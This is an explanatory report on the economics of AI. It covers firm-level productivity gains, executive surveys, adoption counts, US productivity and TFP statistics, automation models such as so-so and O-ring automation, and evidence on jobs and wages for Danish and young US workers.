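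Saving a worker an hour raises output only if the hour goes to other useful work. In call centres this happens automatically, because the next customer is already waiting. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes how Alibaba also pays its customer service workers per chat, adjusted for quality. Most office workers earn a salary, and somebody who finishes a report early may polish it, answer emails or take a longer lunch. The worker may be better off, but the firm produces no more. Call-centre experiments therefore probably overstate what an ordinary office would gain from the same tool.

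Finishing the extra work then depends on whoever handles the next step. If developers submit twice as many changes and the same colleagues approve them, the queue grows and customers get new features no sooner. Google's DORA programme, which studies how software teams work, has linked AI adoption to faster delivery but also to less stable software, so some teams may be letting the extra code through without enough testing. A firm that makes 50% more ads will sell more only if a shortage of ads was holding back its sales. Jones's weak-link argument applies here within a single office, and it could explain why a better coding model might not lead to more finished work.

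All of these losses can shrink. Better models need less checking, and managers can hire more reviewers or have another AI system do part of the reviewing. But the firm has to decide to change how work is reviewed, and a worker with a chatbot subscription cannot do that alone.

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about what AI had done for their businesses. Central banks helped the survey reach senior people, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, between November 2025 and January 2026. AI was in use at 69% of the firms, most commonly to generate text. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours.

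An hour and a half of AI use is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI made people 30% (the top of the usual workplace range) more productive during that time, it would save them 27 minutes, or 1.1% of the week. Some staff, especially programmers, presumably use it much more. But where people use AI this little, even an excellent model cannot change a firm's output much.

Of the executives, 89% said AI had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment, which is consistent with that arithmetic. If AI affected only the firms that use it, at most about one in six of those firms reported any change in productivity.

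Other surveys are far more positive. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in June 2026 that 71% of small firms using AI had reported higher productivity, according to Princeton Info's *Census Bureau: AI takes a bigger role in business*. Both results can be true, because an owner whose invoices take half as long may well report higher productivity, but sales per employee rise only if the saved time leads to more sales or fewer staff.

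The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect larger gains over the next three years. On average, they forecast that productivity will rise by 1.4%, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%, so nearly half of the gain would come from employing fewer people. American executives forecast a 2.25% rise in productivity. The average forecast is a little under half a percentage point a year, which is closer to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 than to Acemoglu's 0.07, although the executives were forecasting labour productivity and the economists TFP. Firms can also win sales from one another, so their individual gains need not add up to the same gain for a country.

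Such forecasts are more reliable about whether firms will use AI than about what they will get from it. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, which TechInformed summarised, compared firms' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In late 2023 firms expected adoption to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By the end of 2025 their forecasts were nearly exact. Just over 20% expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and about 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

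Executives also describe AI's benefits to investors mainly in the future tense. For *AI and Productivity* (2026), researchers at the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, searched about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. They picked out sentences about productivity and used a language model to identify those about AI. AI's share of the productivity sentences rose from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% in the last quarter of 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

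About 95% of the sentences about AI and productivity were about the future, compared with 74% of other sentences about productivity. If the 95% held at the end of 2025, fewer than one productivity sentence in a hundred described something AI had already done. According to CIO Dive, the researchers took the talk as a sign that companies were investing and experimenting. Executives have a motive to sound optimistic about AI to shareholders, which makes the scarcity of claims about past results more telling.

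### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% said in September 2023 that they had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and about 10% said so by late 2025. When the Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, the figure jumped to about 18%. The AI Frontiers figure of under 10% in most sectors is consistent with responses to the older, narrower question.

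*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by Kent Applied, reproduces the Census Bureau's series, in which adoption on the broader question rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), averages six surveys from the same data and finds that adoption has reached about 41% among firms with at least 250 employees. On 19 October, under a presidential order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question. The change seems to have made little difference, since adoption was 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two surveys.

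Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but its data cover only firms in the records of Ramp, a company that handles business payments. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares Ramp's figure with the Bureau's and one from the consultancy McKinsey, and concludes that there is no single adoption rate.

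| Count | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, two weeks to 1 November 2026 | US businesses with employees | Any business function in the past two weeks | 25% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Businesses in Ramp's payments data | Paid for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Firms in four countries | The firm uses AI now | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

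Firm size explains some of the spread. The Bureau's headline figure counts a two-person plumbing business the same as a bank. When Bonney and colleagues weighted firms by number of employees, adoption in the winter of 2025–26 was 32% rather than 18%. None of these counts measures how much a firm uses AI. Of the firms that used it, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer, usually sales and marketing, strategy or IT. Only about one business in ten answered the survey, so even the Bureau's figure is less reliable than its sample size suggests.

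Official counts of firms using AI miss some use by employees. Staff used AI for work in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it as a business. Bengio and colleagues cite survey data showing that 46% of US workers used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024. An employee who drafts emails with a chatbot without telling their employer may save time, but the employer can't redesign a process around a tool it doesn't know about.

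### What the small effects support

These results fit Acemoglu's forecast well for the years up to early 2026. Gains on particular tasks were real, but in most firms they were too narrow and too diluted to show up. The results are weaker evidence that the effect is as small as Acemoglu thinks, because executives who report no effect may have missed a modest gain. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate amounts to about 2% over three years, and prices, competitors and the general state of the economy move a firm's sales per employee by more than that.

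The productivity J-curve could also explain weak results, but surveys so far show little of the reorganisation it requires. In the St. Louis Fed's May survey of firms in and around Missouri and Arkansas, 34% said that only a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another 25% were still testing it (*New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*). Light use is the simpler explanation for these firms' results.

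There is better evidence that firms benefit from reorganising around AI. In a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, researchers told some of the firms how other companies had reorganised production around AI. Those firms then found 44% more uses for it than the rest, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. The revenue figure warrants caution because a few successes can dominate the total in a group of startups. Young firms also have few old routines to give up, so older firms may benefit less. Still, the researchers provided only information, which suggests that many firms lack a clear idea of where AI would help them and that better models alone would not give them one.

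Studies of larger samples have found similar results. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found that investment in AI raises firms' productivity by building up organisation capital, the lasting know-how a firm gains through experience. The paper measured organisation capital from workers' job descriptions. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more of their functions also perform better commercially, although successful firms may have more money to spend on AI.

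On balance, the slow-payoff position explains the differences between firms better than Acemoglu's does, because firms with similar tools get very different results depending on how they use them. But the startup result casts doubt on whether the payoff must take decades, since advice alone changed what those firms got from AI.

The claim that the largest gains need near-complete automation remains untested, because no firm in these studies had automated nearly all of its work. Jones and Tonetti would expect partial automation to have a small effect, so finding one is not evidence against their view.

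The survey of executives also stopped in January 2026, and most of the three years it asked about came before AI agents could handle long tasks. The executives' forecast of a 1.4% gain runs to about the end of 2028, and Yotzov and colleagues could repeat the survey then. If nine in ten executives still saw no effect while their staff were using agents for much of the working day, light use could no longer explain the result.

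## What national productivity figures show

Nine in ten executives said that AI had not changed their sales per employee, yet US productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. Output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses rose at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the largest rise since the same quarter of 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

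### Faster than the last cycle, close to the long-run average

Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4%. Recessions and recoveries push such figures up and down, so the Bureau also compares whole business cycles. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, against 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. After nearly seven years of faster growth, output per hour is about 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace.

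AI probably explains little of that 5%. The faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out. Growth was unusually slow in the years after 2007, and the faster rate of 2.3% is barely above the 2.2% average since 1947.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, published in November 2026, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. They still consider AI a general-purpose technology and think large, lasting productivity effects are likely.

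The pickup also happened almost entirely outside factories. Manufacturing productivity has grown by 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year. If AI is behind any of today's growth, its effect is mostly in offices, shops and software, whereas the productivity boom from electricity in the 1920s was strongest in manufacturing.

### Why one quarter says little

An annualized rate shows what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year, so a small error in the quarterly data makes a big difference to the rate. Output per hour rose about 1.2% between July and September. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the annualized rate at 3.6%, and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the rise over the year. A month later, the Bureau had better data and raised its estimate of output by about 0.3%, which lifted the annualized rate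 to 4.9%.

US productivity grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but was up only 1.9% from a year earlier, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US Productivity Rebounds*. Growth slowed to 1.8% in the fourth quarter, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), and was 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America. The third-quarter jump was therefore not the start of an AI boom.

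Trade can also distort quarterly figures. When calculating GDP, statisticians subtract imports and add goods that firms put into storage, but they do not always record the two at the same time. The Productivity Institute's *Q2 2025 US Productivity Growth Rebounds in 2025 Second Quarter* describes how imports and inventories surged in early 2025, then fell by more than they had risen.

Hours worked are uncertain as well. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the Bureau, but leave them out of state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers. When the Bureau later corrects its job counts using the state reports, it can remove people who are still working, which makes hours look too low and productivity too high. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* suggests this problem may have grown in 2024 and 2025, but still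 finds a real improvement in trend productivity growth, from below 2% in the 2010s to about 2.5%.

In the Bureau's latest release, output per hour at corporations outside finance rose by 5.0% over the year, about twice as much as in the business sector as a whole. This figure favours the AI optimists more than the headline does. But these corporations produce more than half of business output, so productivity in the rest of the sector would have had to fall for both figures to be right. A mismatch between the two measures is more likely.

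### Total factor productivity slowed in 2025

Extra equipment alone can raise labour productivity, so total factor productivity (TFP) is the better test of whether AI is making work more efficient. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives the following annual growth rates for private businesses outside farming.

| | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
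|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for a little over half of the improvement since 2019, and more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce account for the rest. But TFP growth nearly halved in 2025, when many more firms began using AI.

The drop in TFP growth between 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence against AI, because annual growth varies too much to reveal an effect of the size most economists expect. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to 0.07 percentage points a year, a tenth of that drop, and even Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points is about the same size as the drop.

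The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimates for a single year can also change by more than Acemoglu's effect. In December 2025, the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) put TFP's contribution to private business growth in 2024 at 1.1 percentage points. Three months later, the Bureau put TFP growth for the same year and sector at 1.6%, because it had raised its figure for output growth by half a point. The 2025 figure is preliminary and could change as much.

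The data centre boom had also had little effect on the growth of the nation's capital by 2024, the latest year with detailed figures. Computers, communications gear and similar equipment added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth that year, down from 0.5 in 2022. For 2025, the Bureau has so far divided capital into only six types, so its figures don't separate AI servers from other equipment such as forklift trucks.

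### Productivity in the industries that use AI most

If AI were already raising national productivity, the gains should be largest in software, finance and professional services, where firms use it most. Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's summary of the Bureau's November 2026 release. In 2024, it rose in 13 of 21.

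*Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) reports that TFP rose in 2024 by 6.0% in retail, 1.2% in professional and technical services, and 0.8% in information. It fell by 0.8% in finance and insurance and by 1.2% in wholesale, which is not known for heavy use of generative AI. Some of the retail gain could come from older kinds of AI that match products to customers, but the ranking does not follow the use of chatbots and coding tools.

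The table gives 2025 labour productivity figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) for four industries whose staff spend much of their time on code, text or analysis.

| Industry | Output per hour, 2025 | Long-run annual average |
|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | +12.9% | +9.7% |
| Newspaper publishers | +4.4% | −0.2% |
| Commercial banking | +3.2% | +2.6% |
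| Engineering services | −0.2% | +1.1% |

Software publishers' productivity grew by about 8.4% a year over the two years, which is below their long-run average. It rose by only 4.0% in 2024, so the other year alone makes them look like a success for AI. Newspapers became more productive because their hours fell by 9.6% while their output fell by 5.6%. AI may have helped them cut staff, but they were doing so long before it.

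Professional and technical services, which include law, consulting and software contracting, offer better evidence for the optimists. The Bureau credits them with most of the improvement in TFP's contribution to growth from the 2007–19 cycle to 2019–24. Again, the timing weakens this evidence, since about half of the later period came before ChatGPT.

More recent figures for the information sector, which includes software, telecoms and data centres, are the strongest sign of an effect so far. Output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector has averaged 7.7% since 2010.

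The sector employs 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. Growth six points above the sector's usual rate would add about 0.4 points to growth in output per worker for the whole economy, a little under half of the amount by which the economy exceeded its average rate.

Part of this gain probably comes from having more machines. A data centre sells a lot of computing and employs few people, so output per worker jumps when one opens, even if nobody has found a better way to work. In 2024, for example, the sector's output rose by 4.1% with slightly less labour, but capital grew by 6.5% and TFP by only 0.8%. The comparable TFP figure for 2026 will show whether the latest jump is different.

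### AI as spending and AI as a tool

AI can raise GDP in two largely separate ways, through investment and through productivity. A company's spending on concrete, cables and electricians raises GDP while it builds a data centre, even if nobody ever uses the building. Only productivity gains can make the country lastingly richer, and they come only when people use AI to do other work better, for example when an insurer settles more claims with the same staff.

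Carollo and colleagues describe the first effect as already large and the second as hard to see. Investment in data centres and their equipment has surged and will probably rise further. This has also pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise headline inflation. Some of the extra spending therefore reflects higher prices, not more equipment.

Imports reduce the first effect. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on servers made abroad. Statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $6 billion as imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. They subtract the imported servers because investment includes them even though they were produced abroad. If an American company designed the chips, its share of the price still counts as US output.

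A steady level of spending also adds nothing to growth. The economy in the table produces about $1,000 and imports 60% of its AI equipment and construction.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI investment | $10 | $15 | $15 |
| Imports | $6 | $9 | $9 |
| Part of GDP | $4 | $6 | $6 |
| Effect on that year's growth | | +0.2 points | none |

Someone who looked only at investment would credit AI with half a percentage point of growth in the second year, two and a half times the true amount. If investment fell back to $10 in a fourth year, the drop would reduce growth by 0.2 points, however useful the data centres had become.

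Even the 0.2 points would add little to productivity. Builders and electricians work hours to produce that output, and if they produce about as much per hour as other workers, output per hour stays about the same.

### Three estimates of AI's contribution

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019. He told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, in July 2026 that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total over that time, and that it still acts mainly as a source of demand. The half point is an informed judgement, since the national figures do not isolate AI's contribution.

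Half a point spread over the whole period is about 0.08 points a year, nearly the same as Acemoglu's forecast. If all of it came after ChatGPT's release, it is about 0.14 points a year, twice Acemoglu's forecast and a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's.

Furman is much more hopeful about the future than this estimate suggests. He expects labour productivity growth to settle near 2.5% a year, up from 1.5% but far below the 10% that some in Silicon Valley hope for. He thinks perhaps 10% of firms have already made large gains and most have barely started. Some, he thinks, are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. Even if the models stopped improving, he says, firms would still have most of the models' current abilities left to exploit.

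Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai almost the opposite. He used growth accounting, which splits growth into the contributions of capital, labour and TFP, and found that TFP did not drive labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. He concluded that the Federal Reserve would be too optimistic if it cut interest rates in expectation of an AI miracle.

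His account of 2024 conflicts with the official figures, which show that TFP made the largest contribution to labour productivity growth that year. His finding for 2026 also predates the strong third quarter. If capital and skills contributed about 1.3 points over the past year, as they did in 2025, then TFP contributed about 1.1 points of the 2.4% growth in labour productivity. TFP could have fallen only if capital's contribution had more than doubled. The data centre boom could have raised that contribution, but probably not by that much.

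Furman and Mihov may disagree less than they seem to. Growth accounting counts the benefit of a new data centre as a contribution from capital, and total factor productivity (TFP) includes only what AI adds beyond its cost. AI could therefore have added Furman's half point through capital even though Mihov found no gain in TFP. Mihov also accepts that AI has raised productivity in some fields.

*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach and estimates AI's effect on the whole economy through software engineering alone. This separates AI's effect from the pandemic and everything else that moves national figures, but it leaves out AI's effect on all other work.

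Any such estimate depends heavily on how one measures a programmer's output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and compared users of AI tools with similar developers. With autonomous coding agents, developers made 180% more commits (saved changes to the code) but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

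When Hulten's theorem is applied to software's 2% share of GDP, the estimated gain depends heavily on how programmers' output is measured. If they produced 180% more for the same cost, each unit of output would cost 64% less and the economy would gain about 1.3%. If they produced 30% more, the increase measured in releases, each unit would cost 23% less and the gain would be about 0.5%. The lower estimate is better because releases are closer to what customers buy. It is still high, because it assumes that every software firm already uses agents and that programmers' time is the only cost.

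Together, the estimates suggest that AI has so far raised the level of US output by a few tenths of a percent, perhaps half a percent or slightly more. An effect of that size is consistent with all three positions in this dispute. The estimates rule out the idea that AI is already transforming national productivity and that revised statistics will show it.

### What the figures leave out

GDP counts most goods and services at the price people pay, so it mostly misses free ones. Suppose a woman used to pay $50 to have her letters translated, and now a chatbot does it for free. She spends the $50 on a dinner instead. GDP does not change, although she now has both the translations and the dinner.

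Official figures can also miss improvements in quality. If a software company adds an AI assistant and raises its subscription from $20 to $25, statisticians have to decide whether customers are getting more software or paying more for the same thing. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, and that new AI features may be part of the reason. To the extent that AI features explain the increase, official figures overstate inflation and understate output. The figures can also overstate productivity when quality falls. A bank that replaces its telephone staff with a poor chatbot will look more productive even though its customers wait longer for an answer.

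A third gap is firms' uncounted investment in reorganising their work, which is the basis of the productivity J-curve. This investment, free services and better quality all reduce measured growth only while the uncounted amount is rising, and free search engines and maps were missing from GDP long before chatbots. To account for half a percentage point of missing growth a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion, the uncounted benefits would have to increase by about $150 billion every year, or nearly $600 for each American adult. That is possible for a year or two, since many people use a chatbot daily and pay nothing, but it becomes less plausible with each further year.

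The Bureau's productivity figures for the business sector leave out government and non-profit institutions because these institutions do not sell most of their output at market prices. This excludes state schools, most universities and many of the hospitals where radiologists work. An AI system that let a non-profit hospital read twice as many scans would not raise the headline figure.

Productivity is becoming harder to track even in some private industries. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing productivity figures for accounting, tax preparation and bookkeeping because its source data had changed. Accountants do much of the routine paperwork that AI handles well, but the Bureau's industry tables will no longer show whether AI makes them more productive.

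## What has happened to jobs and wages

US payroll records show no widespread job losses from AI, but they do show firms hiring fewer young people into occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of that drop AI caused. Theory alone cannot settle the question, because automating some of a job's tasks can raise or lower employment and pay.

### How automation removes work and creates it

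Automation displaces workers when a machine takes over their tasks. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on other things, both of which create work. New technology also creates new tasks, such as checking an AI system's answers. Whether jobs disappear depends on whether displacement outweighs the other two effects.

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, measured displacement and new tasks in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to machines, its pay fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative pay rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%.

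By these estimates, a group that lost 10% of its tasks would need about 14% more new tasks to recover its relative pay, but only about 3% more to recover its hours. Automation and new tasks together account for at least two-thirds of the change in pay differences between the groups. The estimates compare groups, so they leave out any gain that reached every group, such as cheaper goods.

Tools that help people with their existing tasks do not necessarily raise pay. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes workers more productive at drilling but not at anything else. If customers want little extra drilling, the workers' pay can fall.

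### So-so automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo introduced the term "so-so automation" in 2019 for technology that displaces workers but saves little money. It hurts workers more than a better technology that takes over the same tasks, because it displaces as many people but creates much less demand for labor.

Suppose a law office spends ten hours on each will, at $50 an hour, and AI replaces four of those hours. One AI system costs $190 per will and another costs $20. Competition makes the office charge what each will costs to produce, and it initially produces 1,000 wills a year.

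| | No AI | So-so AI | Cheap AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's work per will | $500 | $300 | $300 |
| AI's cost per will | none | $190 | $20 |
| Price of a will | $500 | $490 | $320 |
| Hours of work if customers want no more wills | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Hours if customers spend the same total on wills | 10,000 | 6,120 | 9,380 |
| Hours if a 1% lower price sells about 1.5% more wills | 10,000 | 6,180 | 11,720 |

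The office could end up needing more people than before with the cheap system, but with the so-so system it loses nearly 40% of its working hours, however keen its customers are, because the price barely changes.

Customers who want no more wills can spend their savings on other things. The so-so system saves them $10,000 a year in total, which pays for 200 hours of other work at $50 an hour. The cheap system saves them $180,000, which pays for 3,600 hours, nearly as many as the 4,000 lost. The real loss with the so-so system would be smaller than in this example because its supplier also employs people, but most of the cost of running AI goes to chips and electricity rather than wages.

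Automation often saves little at first, because firms switch as soon as a machine is slightly cheaper than the worker. Workers then benefit if the machine keeps getting cheaper, as long as people still do part of the work. If the next version of the software also did the other six hours of work, extra demand for wills would create no work in the office.

So-so automation can do lasting damage when it takes over the work that beginners learn from. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models people choosing between a career that requires junior work before senior work and a job that needs no experience. In the model, automating the junior work lowers junior pay to the cost of the machine, but it raises senior pay because cheaper junior work makes each senior more productive. The table applies the paper's wage formulas to a career that pays $40,000 a year in its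 first half and $60,000 in its second. The last column adds junior and senior pay, after cutting senior pay by a third because it comes years later.

| Machine's cost, compared with juniors' old pay | Junior pay | Senior pay | Value of the career to a beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | $40,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 5% less | $38,000 | $62,100 | $79,400 |
| Half | $20,000 | $95,200 | $83,500 |
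| A quarter | $10,000 | $151,200 | $110,800 |

When the machine saves only 5%, seniors gain about as much as juniors lose, but the gain comes too late in a career to make up for the loss. Fewer people enter the career, so the economy later has fewer experienced workers and long-run output falls. When the savings are large, the career becomes more attractive. People who are already senior benefit in every case because they never received the lower junior pay.

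Asriyan and colleagues tested the idea on industrial robots in the United States. Industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks lost more jobs, ended up with older workforces and had a wider pay gap between younger and older workers. Because robots do physical work, this shows only that the mechanism can operate, not that AI has triggered it.

### When one task multiplies the rest

Kremer's theory of weak links is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to a single job in *O-Ring Automation*. They assume that the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, as in cooking, where one botched step can ruin the whole dish. A worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the rest, and doing those better raises the value of all the work.

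*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, works through the model with an example. Suppose someone has eight hours for four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and two hours gives a quality of 1. Output is the four qualities multiplied together, and AI does each task with a quality of 1.

| Tasks AI does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Share of tasks automated |
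|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| 4 | none | none | 1 | 100% |

An exposure index that adds up tasks would rate the job as three-quarters gone when AI does three of its four tasks. In the model, the worker would then help to produce four times as much as before, and would probably earn more. Output would stay at 1 even if an AI system half as good as the worker took over two tasks. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

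They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once, even if AI improves gradually, because automating one task changes the return from automating others. A worker's pay could therefore rise for years and then collapse when AI takes over the last task.

The assumption that quality rises in proportion to time is optimistic, because a doctor with four times as long for each patient would probably do better, but not four times better. Higher output per worker can also mean fewer workers. In an example from Imas's essay, ten people each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten each. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine of the people lose their jobs.

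The number of tasks in a job also affects a firm's incentive to automate. Suppose that automating a task costs a firm $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm must keep paying the worker, but if that task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary and has much more reason to spend the money. The essay therefore expresses more concern about the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on most measures of AI exposure. Radiologists, with about 27 tasks and rapidly rising pay, fit the O-ring account well.

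### Danish workers two years after ChatGPT

The best evidence on what happens to people who use AI comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, programmers, teachers and office clerks. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours had changed since before ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and similar non-users.

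Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference in earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either, and the result holds for daily users and in each of the 11 occupations. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%.

Chatbots saved roughly 3% of working time. If employers had passed all of that saving on to workers, pay would have risen by about 3%, which the data rule out. Employers could have passed on a third of it, though, and the 2026 estimates would not have detected the increase. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work.

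Chatbots created new tasks, such as reviewing AI output and writing rules for its use. About 17% of users had taken on such tasks where employers promoted chatbots, and about 8% where they did not. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the pay of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' pay. Too few people switched to affect average pay. Chatbots may not have caused the switches, since ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

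The Danish comparison would miss an effect that reached users and non-users alike. If chatbots lowered the market rate for routine writing, for example, everyone paid to do it would earn less. The data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could handle long tasks, so the study is a good guide to the effects of chatbots but not to those of the agents of 2026.

US studies of the same early period have found different effects. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in exposed occupations, with little or no effect on unemployment. It also cites Dominski and Lee, who used a national household survey and found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours where exposure increased.

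### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns people aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

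Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

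Firms opened the gap by hiring less. After 2022, people in both exposed and other jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Young people already working in exposed occupations were therefore fairly safe, but graduates had a harder time finding a first job in them.

The total effect is still small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the workers in the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-percentage-point difference in growth among those workers equals at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Over the whole period, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for all occupations.

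Employment of young workers fell in occupations where Anthropic's data show people mostly handing whole tasks to Claude, but held steady or grew where people mostly work on tasks together with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces what graduates learn from books more easily than what people learn from experience. In the O-ring model's terms, a beginner's job may also consist of fewer tasks, most of them easy to check.

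Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salaries changed similarly in occupations exposed to AI and in others, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Other evidence fits the career model of Asriyan and colleagues better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, reports that advertised jobs for beginner software developers fell by 27% in four years while pay for senior developers rose sharply. But the payroll records do not clearly support the model, since pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones in the years after ChatGPT's release.

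### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax rules and education

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides their exposure to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison while allowing for other explanations. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The figures come from firms with records going back to 2018 and have a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 points either way.

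| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work, measured from job advertisements | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

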